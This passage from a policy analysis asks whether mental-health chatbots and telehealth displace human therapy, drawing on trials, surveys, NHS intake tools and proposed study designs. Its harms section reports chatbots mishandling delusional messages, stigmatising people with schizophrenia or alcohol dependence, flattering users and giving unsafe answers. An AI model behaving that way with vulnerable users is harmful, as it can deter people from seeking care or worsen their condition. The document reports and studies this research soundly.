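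The CBO may also have changed its view. Inside Health Policy reports that the CBO later estimated the cost of a two-year extension at about $2.4 billion. Lobbyists said this was lower than its previous estimates and might be a sign that the CBO was starting to treat some kinds of telehealth as a substitute. The claim that 74% far exceeds the CBO's assumption therefore deserves little weight.

### Flat totals and full diaries

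Two larger American studies do have comparison groups. Lee, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *The volume of outpatient office visits did not increase*, used Medicare claims for 60 million patients to compare medical specialties. By 2021–24, telehealth made up 5.3% of visits to surgeons and other specialists who rarely use it, 9.1% in a middle group that included family doctors, and 43.8% in psychiatry and psychology. Visits fell by 14% in the first group, 17% in the middle group, and 18% in psychiatry and psychology. If telehealth generated a lot of extra care, visits should have fallen least in psychiatry and psychology.

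Psychiatry and surgery differ in many other ways, and the pandemic may have affected them differently. Michigan Medicine's *With telehealth coverage on the brink* adds that the data leave out therapists whom patients pay themselves. A patient who moved from a Medicare psychiatrist to a private therapist would appear to have stopped treatment.

Mafi, Vangala and colleagues (2026), in *Telemedicine Adoption, US Ambulatory Visits, and Total Medical Spending, 2019-2023*, compared regions instead, using records for 3.04 million insured adults. Telehealth accounted for 40.7% of 2020 visits in the fifth of regions that used it most and 2.5% in the fifth that used it least. From 2019 to 2021–23, total visits (in person and remote) fell by 2.4% and spending fell by 0.5% in the high-use regions relative to the low-use ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. UCLA Health's press release,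 *Telemedicine has not led to increased use of medical care*, misreports the 2.4% fall in total visits as a fall in telehealth visits.

Given the margins of error, the true difference in visits could be anywhere from an 8.1% fall to a 3.6% rise, a range that just includes the Israeli increase of 3.5%. For spending, the range is from a 13.1% fall to a 13.9% rise. Mafi and colleagues say their findings ease concerns about large spending increases, but a rise of 13.9% would be very large.

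Their study also provides less evidence about therapy than its size suggests. Mafi and colleagues didn't use mental health visits as an outcome because trends in those visits had already diverged between the regions before the pandemic. And they followed only people who had insurance throughout 2018–23, which leaves out many of those with the worst access to care.

Other American studies find small increases. AJMC's *Telemedicine May Reduce Low-Value Testing and Related Costs in Medicare Beneficiaries* (2025) reports slightly more visits among Medicare patients whose health systems used more telehealth. *Telehealth Adoption and Discontinuation by US Hospitals*, which covers 2016 to 2018, finds that hospitals had more outpatient visits and higher costs after they began offering video consultations. Overall, telehealth from existing American providers seems to have added few or no visits.

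Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because most clinicians work to fixed schedules. If a psychiatrist with a full schedule of 30 appointments a week moves 12 of them to video, total visits don't change, and any study of totals will find that telehealth replaced in-person care one for one. But the total can't show whether the video appointments went to the same patients as before or to 12 people in a town with no psychiatrist, who took the places of 12 others.

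Politicians hoped telehealth would reach patients in towns with no psychiatrist. About 60% of American counties have none, according to the March 2026 study *Mental Health Specialist Telemedicine Uptake and Patient Location*. To check whether telehealth had reached such places, Jacob Jorem of Harvard Medical School and colleagues used the Medicare bills of 17,742 mental health specialists from 2018 to 2023. The share of rural patients was only 0.9 percentage points higher among specialists who used telehealth heavily than among those who used it less, according to Brown University's *Growth in telemedicine has not improved mental health care access*. The share of patients from areas short of mental health care was 0.1 points higher.

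The share of patients living at least 20 miles away was 2.6 percentage points higher for providers who used telehealth heavily, but most of the increase came from existing patients who had moved. These providers' share of new patients was 3.6 points lower. If video makes it easier to keep existing patients, fewer appointments open up for new ones. Patients benefit from keeping the same therapist after a move, but this doesn't help people on a waiting list. The researchers attribute part of the problem to licensing, because therapists usually need a licence in the patient's state.

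### Why the estimates differ so much

Apart from flaws in the methods, clinician capacity probably explains more of the spread in the estimates than anything else. Telehealth companies bring in their own doctors and can add appointments when demand rises. At the largest Swedish company, about 80% of patients had an appointment within half an hour. When a patient's usual doctor offers video, those visits take up time in the same working day. The estimates fit this division fairly well, at 12% in California and 45% in Sweden, where companies supplied the doctors, and roughly 85% in Israel, where patients mostly saw their own. Total visits to existing American providers barely grew.

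Payment rules work in the same direction. Swedish clinics get much of their money as a fixed sum per registered patient, and a nurse decides who needs to see a doctor. The app companies earn a fee for every consultation, and the largest ones connect patients directly to a doctor. This gives the companies an incentive to accept people whom a clinic would turn away. The salaried Israeli doctors had no such incentive.

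Estimates also depend on what counts as a replaced visit. The Swedish estimate is 45% if only visits to clinic doctors count and 63% if visits to nurses and midwives do too. Lum and colleagues use "substitution" to mean delivering a visit remotely instead of in person, and do not estimate what each patient would otherwise have done. For a chatbot, the estimate will depend heavily on whether a call to a helpline or a chat with a school counsellor counts as human help.

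### What carries over to AI

Chatbots are more like the Swedish apps than an Israeli family doctor because they add capacity instead of using a clinic's own, and they can expand without hiring people to hold the conversations. A smaller share of their use should therefore displace existing care than in telehealth, and total use should have more room to grow. A chatbot also doesn't need a therapist licensed in the user's state, which removes one of the barriers that kept telehealth out of rural areas.

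But a low displacement share would be less reassuring for a chatbot than for telehealth. Suppose a clinic offers 1,000 courses of therapy a year and 20,000 people in its area use a chatbot. If 500 of them would otherwise have had therapy at the clinic, the displacement share is 2.5%, and the company can truthfully say that 97.5% of its users are new. Yet those 500 people would have filled half of the clinic's places. An evaluator should therefore report both the percentage and the number of people who gave up human help, and compare that number with the number of places.

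Chatbots also threaten jobs more than telehealth does, because a video appointment still fills a therapist's hour, while a chatbot that replaces therapy leaves that hour empty. The Swedish break-even rule shows how strong a funder's incentive to cut therapy could be. At invented prices of £10 per chatbot user and £500 per course of therapy, the funder breaks even when only 2% of users have given up therapy. In the example above, 20,000 users cost £200,000 and the 500 empty places are worth £250,000, but the funder gets that money only by closing the places. Because a chatbot costs so little per user, it can reach many people, but cutting human care also becomes profitable after only a little substitution.

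Other parts of the telehealth evidence apply less well to chatbots. Online consultations can be counted against clinic visits because a doctor conducts both and can prescribe and refer in both. But a chatbot user might have 200 conversations in the time a patient has 10 therapy sessions, and a ratio of conversations to sessions would mean very little. Researchers would do better to count people or courses of care. They would also need to follow people for longer than 120 days, since someone might gradually stop going to therapy over a year.

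People also may not use a service just because it is available. Lum and colleagues found that older and rural veterans were more willing than others to wait for an in-person appointment instead of taking one by video. If they feel the same way about chatbots, some of the people with the least access to therapy will be slow to use them. And if the Swedish pattern holds, many of the new users will have mild or passing worries, so the total benefit could be modest even if there are many new users.

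The research designs used for telehealth apply to chatbots better than the numbers do. A chatbot company that starts charging or sets an age limit creates the same kind of sudden change as a Swedish 20th birthday, and researchers could look for a rise in therapy appointments just afterward. A health service that plans to offer a chatbot could produce even better evidence by launching it first in a random half of its clinics. Both designs require linking chatbot use to appointment records. This was possible for the Swedish apps because the regions paid for the consultations and recorded each one. A health service that buys a chatbot could require similar records in the contract, but clinics have no record of people using ChatGPT at home. Researchers mostly have to ask those people what they would have done otherwise, and if Ellegård and colleagues are right about the American surveys, the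 answers will overstate how many would have seen a professional.

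## Finding out what chatbot users gain and what human help they give up

The main American surveys of chatbot users cover who uses AI, whether users went on to see a professional, and whether they see one less often than before. The answers help identify people who might be giving up human help, but they don't give the share of users who are, because the surveys don't cover what people would have done without AI.

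### Who asks AI about their mental health

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, polled a nationally representative sample of 1,343 adults in late February and early March. In the previous year, 16% had asked AI about their mental health, including 28% of those aged 18 to 29 and 8% of those aged 50 and over. The figure was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured adults.

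Age may explain part of the insurance gap, since young adults are more likely both to use AI and to lack insurance. Most users have insurance, because far more adults are insured than not.

When KFF asked people why they had turned to AI for physical or mental health advice, 65% said a major reason was that they wanted a quick answer. Only 19% said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a professional, and 18% that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. Among users under 30, 38% gave this last reason. Lack of access therefore drives a good deal of use by young people, but most users have other reasons.

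Of the people who had asked about mental health, 42% said they later followed up with a mental health professional. The other 58% include people who needed no treatment, people who couldn't get any, and people who would have seen a therapist if the chatbot hadn't seemed good enough. Only the last group is substitution, and the poll can't separate it from the others. Nor can it show how many of the 42% already had a therapist. (With 234 users in the sample, both figures could also be off by eight points.)

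PBS reported that AI hasn't stopped people from seeking professional care, citing the same poll's finding that about 80% of adults had consulted a professional about their health in the past year. This is weak evidence, because the 80% would still include someone who gave up therapy but saw a doctor about a bad knee.

The number of people involved is large and probably growing. In June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In *Your New Therapist*, Tom Insel, a former head of the National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5% to 10% of ChatGPT users rely on it for mental health support. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users then, so this second-hand estimate implies 40 to 80 million people. If even 2% of the low end, 40 million, had given up a therapist, that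 would be 800,000 patients.

### Why 28% is not the displacement share

One survey comes closer to measuring substitution. In October 2025, Michiko Ueda of Syracuse University and colleagues questioned 1,805 Americans aged 18 to 49, of whom 638 used AI for mental health support at least one day in a typical week. Of these users, 511 had seen a mental health professional at some point, and the survey asked them whether they saw professionals more or less often since they started using AI. Ueda, in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026), reports these answers:

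| AI users who had ever seen a professional | Number | Fewer visits | Same | More visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 511 | 28.4% | 57.3% | 14.3% |
| Seeing one now | 172 | 15.7% | 58.7% | 25.6% |
| Saw one only in the past | 339 | 34.8% | 56.6% | 8.6% |
| Heavy AI users | 83 | 50.6% | 37.3% | 12.0% |

Ueda's *Is AI Replacing Human Mental Health Professionals?* (2025), an earlier brief on the same survey, suggests that some users may be replacing human counselling with AI. Some probably are, but 28.4% is not a good estimate of how many.

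The survey asked whether people's visits to professionals had changed *since* they started using AI, but visits can change for many other reasons. Someone who started using ChatGPT halfway through a successful course of therapy and finished the course a month later would report fewer visits, and so would someone whose insurance had run out. Of the 145 people who reported fewer visits, 118 were no longer seeing a professional at all, and the survey didn't ask why they had stopped.

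Among people still in treatment, more reported an increase in visits than a decrease. This doesn't show that chatbots lead people to therapy, because anyone who had abandoned therapy for a chatbot would be in the group below instead. Worsening depression might also lead someone to see a therapist and talk to ChatGPT more often.

The survey lacked a comparison group because it didn't ask another 756 people in the sample, who had seen a professional but didn't use AI for support, whether their visits had changed. If 25% of them had also cut back over the same period, AI could account for only about 3 of the 28 percentage points, compared with 18 if 10% had. Even this comparison would be imperfect, because AI users were more likely to have symptoms of depression or anxiety.

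The survey could also miss some substitution. The displacement share covers all 638 users, including the 127 who had never seen a professional. If none of those 127 would have seen one, the share of users reporting fewer visits is 145 out of 638, or 23%. But some might have been about to book a first appointment when they decided ChatGPT was enough. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 28%.

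The sample came from a commercial online panel, and its members seem unusually keen on AI. In an average week, 35% of them used it for mental health support, a higher share than KFF found in any age group over a whole year. The answers also don't show how much care people gave up, so someone who went from weekly to fortnightly sessions can't be distinguished from someone who stopped altogether.

The result for heavy users deserves the most attention, even though there were few of them. About half reported fewer visits, and people who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Some may have turned to AI after losing their therapist. But if AI led to the drop in visits, it is replacing human care for the people a bad reply could harm most.

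### What chatbots add to no treatment

Substitution matters less if the chatbot works well. Trials that compare a chatbot with a waiting list can estimate b_A, the chatbot's benefit relative to no help, but not b_H, the benefit of human care.

The best-known result for a generative chatbot, which composes its own replies, comes from the Therabot trial of March 2025. Dartmouth researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression.

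That figure compares users with themselves four weeks earlier, and some people on the waiting list will have improved too. In *Are Therapy Chatbots Effective for Depression and Anxiety?*, a review written with ChatGPT's help, Campbell puts the effect on depression relative to the waiting list at 0.85 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.90 at eight. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

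*Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis, published in November, that pooled 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. The average effect on depression was 0.21, a quarter of Therabot's. The effect on anxiety was 0.14 and not statistically significant. When a more cautious statistical method was used, the interval for depression included zero. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

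Reviews of other sets of chatbots also find modest effects. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a review of 39 trials that found effect sizes of 0.31 for depression and 0.28 for anxiety. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026) finds an effect size of 0.40 for depression but almost zero for anxiety. Chatbots seem likely to have a small average benefit for depression, but the evidence for anxiety is inconsistent.

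Therabot did so much better because its users had more to gain than people with mild symptoms, and because clinicians supervised the chatbot. Comparing it with a waiting list probably also made its benefit look larger. People who get a new app receive some attention and expect to feel better, unlike people on a waiting list, so the measured benefit includes the effects of both attention and expectation.

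Researchers try to remove this advantage by comparing chatbots with stronger alternatives. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (2026), a review of trials with students, finds an effect of 0.41 on depression when the control group got little or nothing. It finds no reliable benefit in two comparisons with another conversational program, but those comparisons were too small to rule one out.

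*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. Depression scores fell by about two and a half points with either chatbot, less than the threshold for a meaningful improvement, and the results for the two chatbots did not differ significantly. With 185 people in three groups, the trial could easily have missed a modest difference. Still, a health service considering a therapy chatbot should ask what it adds to the free one that many patients already use.

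The longest of these trials found no benefit. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes how researchers gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from American minority groups either a generative chatbot about maternal health or monthly children's books. After a year, the groups' depression scores differed by 0.23 points on a 27-point scale, and the confidence interval rules out an average gain of much more than one point. But the chatbot was not a therapy chatbot, and people didn't have to be distressed to take part, so many had little room to improve.

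This trial also looked at participants' use of human care, which few others do. The groups did not differ significantly in emergency visits or check-ups after birth. That is mildly reassuring for anyone worried about the chatbot replacing human care, but participants reported their own visits and the trial didn't track therapy.

Short trials may overstate how much chatbots help if the benefit fades. Campbell describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials, mostly of older chatbots, in which the effects on depression and anxiety were no longer significant three months later. Dropout is another problem, since on average about 21% of people leave chatbot trials early, and more leave longer ones. If those who leave are the ones the chatbot didn't help, an analysis of the rest will overstate b_A.

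Comparing heavy and light users doesn't solve these problems, because people choose how much to use a chatbot. Heavier users improved more in a study of Wysa cited by Purohit and Heuer, and were more anxious in the maternal trial, but neither result shows whether the chatbot caused the difference.

### Comparing chatbots with human care

To estimate b_A and b_H for the same kind of person, a trial needs one group that uses the chatbot, one that gets human care and one that gets neither. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial with 977 distressed university students in Israel. For 12 weeks, one group used Kai, a chatbot that combines structured exercises with open conversation. Another attended group therapy in person, and the third waited.

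Compared with the waiting list, Kai improved depression scores by 1.91 points and group therapy improved them by 1.25, but the difference between the two was not significant under the trial's strict threshold. Kai also improved anxiety scores by 2.08 points compared with the waiting list, while group therapy had no effect on anxiety.

With these numbers, b_A is about one and a half times b_H for depression. For anxiety, b_H is zero, so the formula implies that students would lose nothing if the therapy groups closed. I doubt many universities should act on that. Group therapy that does no better than a waiting list for anxiety doesn't represent human care in general, and most of the students had mild symptoms. The researchers excluded anyone who had a severe psychiatric disorder or was already in therapy.

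Kai users' anxiety fell by 0.9 points over time, while it rose by about 1.2 in both of the other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage comes from other students getting worse. Protecting students through a stressful term is useful, but it is different from curing anxiety they already have.

The advantage over the waiting list lasted for three months after the programme, although 36% of students had dropped out by then. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes an April 2026 paper by the same lead researcher, with 995 students, the same three groups and very similar results. The two papers may draw on the same trial, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

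*Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* summarises one older trial with a result in the same direction. Four weeks of Woebot, a chatbot that worked from prewritten scripts, were "noninferior" to a clinician-led therapy group for depression, meaning that Woebot was not worse by more than a margin the researchers had chosen. The review gives no effect size. Both this trial and the Israeli one used group therapy, so neither is evidence that a chatbot can replace a therapist who sees one patient at a time.

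One could instead compare results from separate trials. Campbell gives the average effect of psychotherapy as 0.85, so an average generative chatbot, at 0.21, would be about a quarter as effective. Therabot would be as effective as a therapist. This range is wide, and the estimated harm from substitution depends on which value is used. The psychotherapy figure also comes from a 1980 review that covered different patients and methods from the chatbot trials.

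Trials may also overstate how much therapy helps people in ordinary care. Insel told KFF Health News that only 40% of Americans who receive mental health care get "minimally acceptable care." A chatbot that replaces bad therapy does less harm than one that replaces good therapy. Trials may overstate the benefits of chatbots too, since people who use one alone at home may get less from it than people in a supervised trial.

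*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that scored the quality of chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human therapists. The chatbots did well on empathy but poorly at fitting techniques to the individual. Such scores can help developers improve a chatbot, but they don't show whether patients recover.

### Evidence of harm

Much of the evidence on harm concerns models that developers have since replaced. Moore and colleagues (2025) tested models including GPT-4o and Meta's Llama models, and found that models often mishandled messages suggesting delusions. The researchers also tested for stigma by briefly describing people with mental health conditions and asking the models, for example, whether they would work closely with each person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards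 people with depression. A patient who meets that attitude might stop seeking help.

In a February 2026 study that SmarterArticles describes, 16 doctors graded 888 chatbot answers to questions about physical health. They judged 5% of Claude's answers unsafe and 13.5% of GPT-4o's. These rates can't be applied to therapy, but they show that the choice of model matters a lot.

No one yet knows how often chatbots harm people in ordinary use. An August 2026 review of 119 papers, reported by SmarterArticles, lists 22 types of harm to mental health and concludes that it is unclear how often basic problems such as flattery and false information occur. According to KFF Health News, users and families have filed at least a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT contributed to deaths or serious harm. OpenAI disputes the allegations, and the lawsuits can't show how common such cases are.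 OpenAI has published data indicating that its safeguards are improving, while some outside research suggests that the problems are getting worse.

None of these tests covers the models that people are using at the end of 2026. Today's models may not fail as often as GPT-4o did, but it would be unwise to assume that the failures have gone. Developers replace models every few months, so a health service can't rely on a single published test and needs to repeat the tests whenever the model behind its chatbot changes.

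Trials are poorly suited to finding rare harms. If 106 people use a chatbot and none comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. Among 40 million users, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean serious harm to 4,000 people.

Researchers also tend to exclude the people at greatest risk, as they did in the Therabot and Kai trials. The estimates of b_A therefore come from people at lower risk, but in Ueda's survey people with suicidal thoughts were more likely to be heavy users.

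### The study that is missing

To measure substitution properly, researchers would need to offer a chatbot to a random selection of people waiting for therapy and then see how many take up the therapy. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent*. They recruited people waiting for NHS talking therapies in London and gave two-thirds of them a version of the chatbot Wysa that drew on a fixed library of content.

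The trial was far too small. Meinert and colleagues wanted 480 people, but approval delays shortened recruitment to four and a half months. They screened 2,161 patients, randomised 76 and had results for 46. Depression scores improved by 2.6 points in both groups, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include substantial benefit or harm.

They also counted therapy sessions from NHS records, which is the most useful part of the study for judging substitution. Wysa users averaged 5.7 sessions and the others 5.9. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about two sessions either way, so Wysa could have displaced a third of the therapy without the trial detecting it. Everyone in the final sample also had at least one session, so the count misses people who felt better or gave up before a first appointment.

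A larger trial could follow everyone on the list through clinic records, including people who never open the chatbot. Suppose that 80% of patients who are offered the chatbot use one, compared with 35% of the other patients, who find ChatGPT for themselves. Suppose also that 65% of the first group and 70% of the second eventually attend therapy. The displacement share is the fall in therapy divided by the rise in chatbot use:

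s = (0.70 − 0.65) / (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.11

About 11% of the additional users gave up therapy. This is the same kind of ratio as in the Swedish study of online doctors, and it doesn't rely on anyone guessing what users would otherwise have done. The estimate assumes that the offer affects attendance only by getting more people to use a chatbot. If the offer itself made patients think the clinic was turning them away, the estimate would be too high.

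The trial would need roughly 1,400 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%. At Meinert and colleagues' rate of recruitment, researchers would have to screen about 78,000 patients. It would be more practical for the clinic to randomise who is offered the chatbot, use anonymised records for everyone, and ask for consent only from those who take up the chatbot or answer questionnaires. An ethics committee would have to approve this.

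Studies would be more informative at clinics where patients wait several months for treatment. SmarterArticles reports that the median NHS talking therapies service starts treatment 21 days after referral, which leaves little time for a chatbot to help or to change anyone's plans. Researchers should also include people with more severe symptoms, with a clinician watching for signs of danger, because results from mild cases won't show what happens to the patients who could be harmed most.

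| What to record | Source | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use in both groups, including ChatGPT at home | App logs and questionnaires | The rise in use, for calculating s |
| Places declined, first appointments and sessions attended | Clinic records | The therapy given up, for calculating s |
| Private therapy, helpline calls and talks with friends | Questionnaires | Other human help given up |
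| Symptoms just before therapy would start | Interviewers who don't know the person's group | b_A |
| Symptoms after 12 months | The same interviewers | Whether giving up therapy did lasting harm |
| Self-harm, emergency visits and deaths | Hospital and death records | Rare but serious harms |
| Who takes each vacated place, and when | Clinic records | The reuse share, r |

Researchers would have to measure symptoms twice because a chatbot's effect could change over time. It might leave people better off after three months but worse off after a year because they missed therapy. Or they might attend less therapy and be just as well after a year, in which case the chatbot did some of the therapist's work. Researchers would also have to compare everyone in one group with everyone in the other, because looking only at people who declined therapy would mix those who had recovered with those who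 had lost hope.

Such a trial would still not estimate b_H, but the clinic could do so by also assigning its earliest appointments by lottery, much as Head Start did with preschool places. One group of patients would then start therapy at once, a second would wait with a chatbot, and a third would wait without one. All three groups would come from the same list.

A trial can also overstate displacement if both groups attend the same clinic. When patients in the chatbot group give up 50 places, the clinic may offer the places to patients in the other group. If those patients would otherwise have missed out, attendance falls by 50 in one group and rises by 50 in the other, so displacement looks twice as large as it is. Randomising whole clinics avoids this because vacated places stay within the same group. This design needs many more patients, since people at one clinic tend to have similar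 results, but it would also show whether clinics with the chatbot end up treating fewer people.

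## Checking where saved staff time goes: digital therapeutics and intake tools

A patient who gives up therapy for a chatbot frees a whole place at the clinic. Most of the software that health services buy frees only part of a therapist's time, such as an hour per patient or ten minutes per assessment. Managers can use that time to treat additional patients, give current patients longer, or let staff catch up on paperwork, or they can employ fewer staff. Only time spent treating additional patients counts towards the reuse share, r. England's NHS Talking Therapies, which treats adults with depression and anxiety disorders, is a good source of evidence because it keeps detailed records and uses software for both treatment and intake.

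### Guided internet therapy

In guided internet therapy, a patient works through a course of cognitive behavioural therapy on a website or app. The software explains the method and sets the exercises, while a practitioner supports the patient and watches for signs that they are getting worse. NICE, which assesses treatments for the NHS, recommends seven such programs for adults while it waits for better evidence. Services may use them only with a trained practitioner or therapist who monitors progress, risks and outcomes.

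Studies generally find that guided internet therapy works about as well as face-to-face therapy, while programs that people use alone work less well and have higher dropout rates. But some of the favourable evidence comes from services where a therapist types to the patient in live sessions. That is telehealth, so the results are little help in judging software that does part of the therapist's job. The University of Sheffield is using NHS records to compare one program, SilverCloud, with brief individual or group therapy. Equal results would not show that SilverCloud works as well as a full course with a therapist.

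In 2024 NICE estimated, based on current NHS practice, that the programs could save about 600 hours of therapist time per 1,000 patients with depression, almost 2,500 hours per 1,000 with social anxiety and over 5,000 hours per 1,000 with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). That is about 36 minutes per patient with depression and over five hours per patient with PTSD.

NICE also gave a much higher figure for depression, 6,800 hours, from rapid assessments that compared the programs with traditional face-to-face therapy. That choice of comparison probably explains most of the gap. Many people with depression in Talking Therapies already get brief guided self-help, and replacing a workbook with an app saves little time. A manager who cut posts expecting to save 6,800 hours but saved only 600 would be short by about six hours per patient.

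To turn the PTSD estimate into courses of treatment, suppose a face-to-face course takes ten hours of a therapist's time and a guided internet course takes five. If 1,000 patients take the internet course instead, the clinic saves 5,000 therapist hours.

| Reuse share (r) | Hours for new patients | Extra face-to-face courses | Or extra internet courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
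| 0.5 | 2,500 | 250 | 500 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row could describe two different clinics. In one, therapists spend the 5,000 hours on patients who need more sessions than usual. In the other, the manager cuts five posts, assuming that each therapist sees patients for 1,000 hours a year. Both clinics would report treating 1,000 people with PTSD and saving 5,000 hours. An evaluator would need staffing records to tell them apart.

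### What happens to minutes saved at intake

An intake tool gathers information from people and refers them to a human service. In Talking Therapies, a chatbot on the service's website can collect a patient's contact details and symptom scores before they first speak to a clinician. Limbic, a British company, says its chatbot saves 12.7 minutes per assessment. Wysa, whose therapy chatbot Meinert and colleagues tested on people waiting for treatment, says its intake tool saves 16 to 21 minutes.

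NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather information for assessments* (2025) shows how minutes saved per referral can add up to large totals. It multiplies possible savings by the 1.83 million referrals that Talking Therapies receives in a year. Saving 15 minutes per referral would free 457,500 hours, enough for 610,000 extra 45-minute appointments.

A clinical expert pointed out that many referrals never lead to an assessment. Counting only the roughly 1.26 million people who reached the service in 2023/24 lowers the estimate from 610,000 appointments to 420,000. The lower estimate still assumes that staff need no training time and that everyone can use the tool.

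The bigger problem is that the calculation assumes a reuse share of 1. NICE warned that whether the saved time leads to extra appointments "will need to be determined locally," and the expert thought clinicians would probably use it to discuss patients' problems in more detail. In its final guidance, NICE said the tools would not lead to more assessment appointments per professional.

For assessments, NICE expects r to be about zero. Patients may still benefit, because clinical experts told NICE that poor information at intake leads to wrong diagnoses, and a longer conversation could get someone into the right treatment sooner. But nobody has measured that benefit well, and a service that spends the saved time on longer conversations can't also promise its funder 420,000 extra appointments.

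### More referrals, the same therapists

The best-known study of an intake chatbot, *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023), measured how many people asked for help. It compared 14 Talking Therapies services that adopted Limbic's chatbot with 14 similar services that used web forms, using data on about 129,400 patients from the three months before and after each launch. Referrals rose by 15% at the services with the chatbot and by 6% at the others.

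*Nature Medicine* published a revised version in 2024. *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an outside review of that version on The Mental Elf, gives the counts behind these percentages. Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 with the chatbot, an increase of 17.5%. The 15% seems to come from dividing the increase by the later total instead of the earlier one. Either way, the rise was much larger than in the comparison group.

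The increases were even larger among some minorities. Referrals rose by 39% among Asian patients and 40% among Black patients, compared with 8% and 4% at the other services. Among non-binary people, a much smaller group, they rose by 179% with the chatbot and fell by 5% without it. Patients from gender minorities were more likely than others to say in their feedback that they liked not having to deal with a person. Some of these people might never have phoned a clinic, so the chatbot probably reached people who would otherwise have gone without help.

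Five of the six authors work for Limbic and own shares in it, and the sixth is a paid consultant to the company. The services also chose whether to adopt the chatbot, and those that did may have been keener to attract patients. Habicht and colleagues reply that no service adopted it as part of a wider digital programme and that referrals rose just after the launch. The Mental Elf's reviewer found the results convincing, and they are plausible, but an independent study that randomly assigned the chatbot to services would be much stronger evidence.

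Habicht and colleagues measured referrals, so they go too far when they conclude that about 14,000 additional patients "found their way into treatment." Talking Therapies gets about 1.8 million referrals a year and gives about 670,000 people a course of treatment after assessment, or 37 for every 100 referrals. At that rate, 14,000 extra referrals would lead to about 5,000 extra courses of treatment, and only if the services had therapists to provide them.

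A hypothetical service gets 1,000 referrals a quarter and has enough staff for 370 courses of treatment. The chatbot brings in 90 more people, of whom 33 would normally go on to treatment. If the therapists are already fully booked, the service still provides 370 courses, and the waiting list grows by 33 people each quarter, or about 130 over a year.

The time saved at intake could prevent this. If all of the roughly 750 people assessed each quarter came through the chatbot, saving 12.7 minutes on each would free about 160 hours. Assessing the newcomers would take about 45 of those hours, leaving more than three hours for each of the 33 who need treatment. That might be enough for guided internet therapy. But if clinicians spend the saved time on longer assessments, as NICE expects, none of it will be left for the newcomers.

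Habicht and colleagues found no sign of such a backlog. Waiting times did not change significantly, and services assessed about the same share of patients as before. If the share held steady while referrals rose, the services must have done more assessments. They may have had more staff, since the NHS was trying to expand access at the time, or they may have reused the time that the chatbot saved. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, another study with authors who developed and sell the tool, found both shorter assessments and shorter waits. This is some evidence that the reuse share is above zero, which conflicts with NICE's expectation. But neither study tracked how individual saved hours were used, and three months is too short to see a slow build-up of people waiting for treatment.

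Even with a fixed number of treatment courses, the chatbot could change who gets them. If more Black and Asian patients apply and get their share of places, treatment becomes fairer to groups that have been underrepresented. Other patients then wait longer, so the service has redistributed help without adding to it.

### NICE's three-year trial period

In July 2025 NICE approved Limbic's and Wysa's intake tools for three years while the companies gather evidence. Services can pay for the tools from their core NHS funding, but the companies must arrange funding for the research. NICE can withdraw its approval if the companies don't produce the evidence.

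The tools are cheap enough to make this a reasonable risk. NICE calculated that a tool that saved no time would still be worth its licence fee if each referral produced a health gain of 0.0003 quality-adjusted life years (one is equal to a year of life in full health). NICE valued each of these years at £20,000, so the fee works out at about £6 a referral. This figure excludes training and safety checks, which can be expensive.

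The existing evidence was thin. Most of it came from the companies or from researchers with ties to them, and Wysa supplied no published studies or comparisons with other ways of referring patients. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) therefore sets out what the companies must show before NICE will recommend routine use:

- how good the information is and whether it improves assessments
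- whether the tools change which treatment patients get and how well they do
- how much staff time the tools save, what they cost, and whether any savings make the service more efficient.

NICE also wants figures on waiting lists, time to treatment and the share of patients who complete treatment. These would help to show whether saved time reaches other patients. The plan leaves out the number of therapist posts, though adding it would take almost no extra work. An evaluator would need that number to tell whether saved time led to longer sessions or to job cuts.

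When NICE published the plan, it listed four studies that might fill some of the gaps. One Limbic study had ended in December 2024 without public results. Wysa's study was due to finish that month and a second Limbic study in December 2025. A third Limbic study, in Surrey, had no published end date. Two of the Limbic studies compare the chatbot with a version of the same tool without AI, so they can show what the AI adds but not how the tool compares with the phone calls and paper forms some services still use. NICE will review the evidence after the three-year period ends in 2028.

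### Whether payers cut human care to buy software

Insurers and governments have so far been reluctant to buy software, although people who fear diversion expect them to buy it and pay for it by cutting human care.

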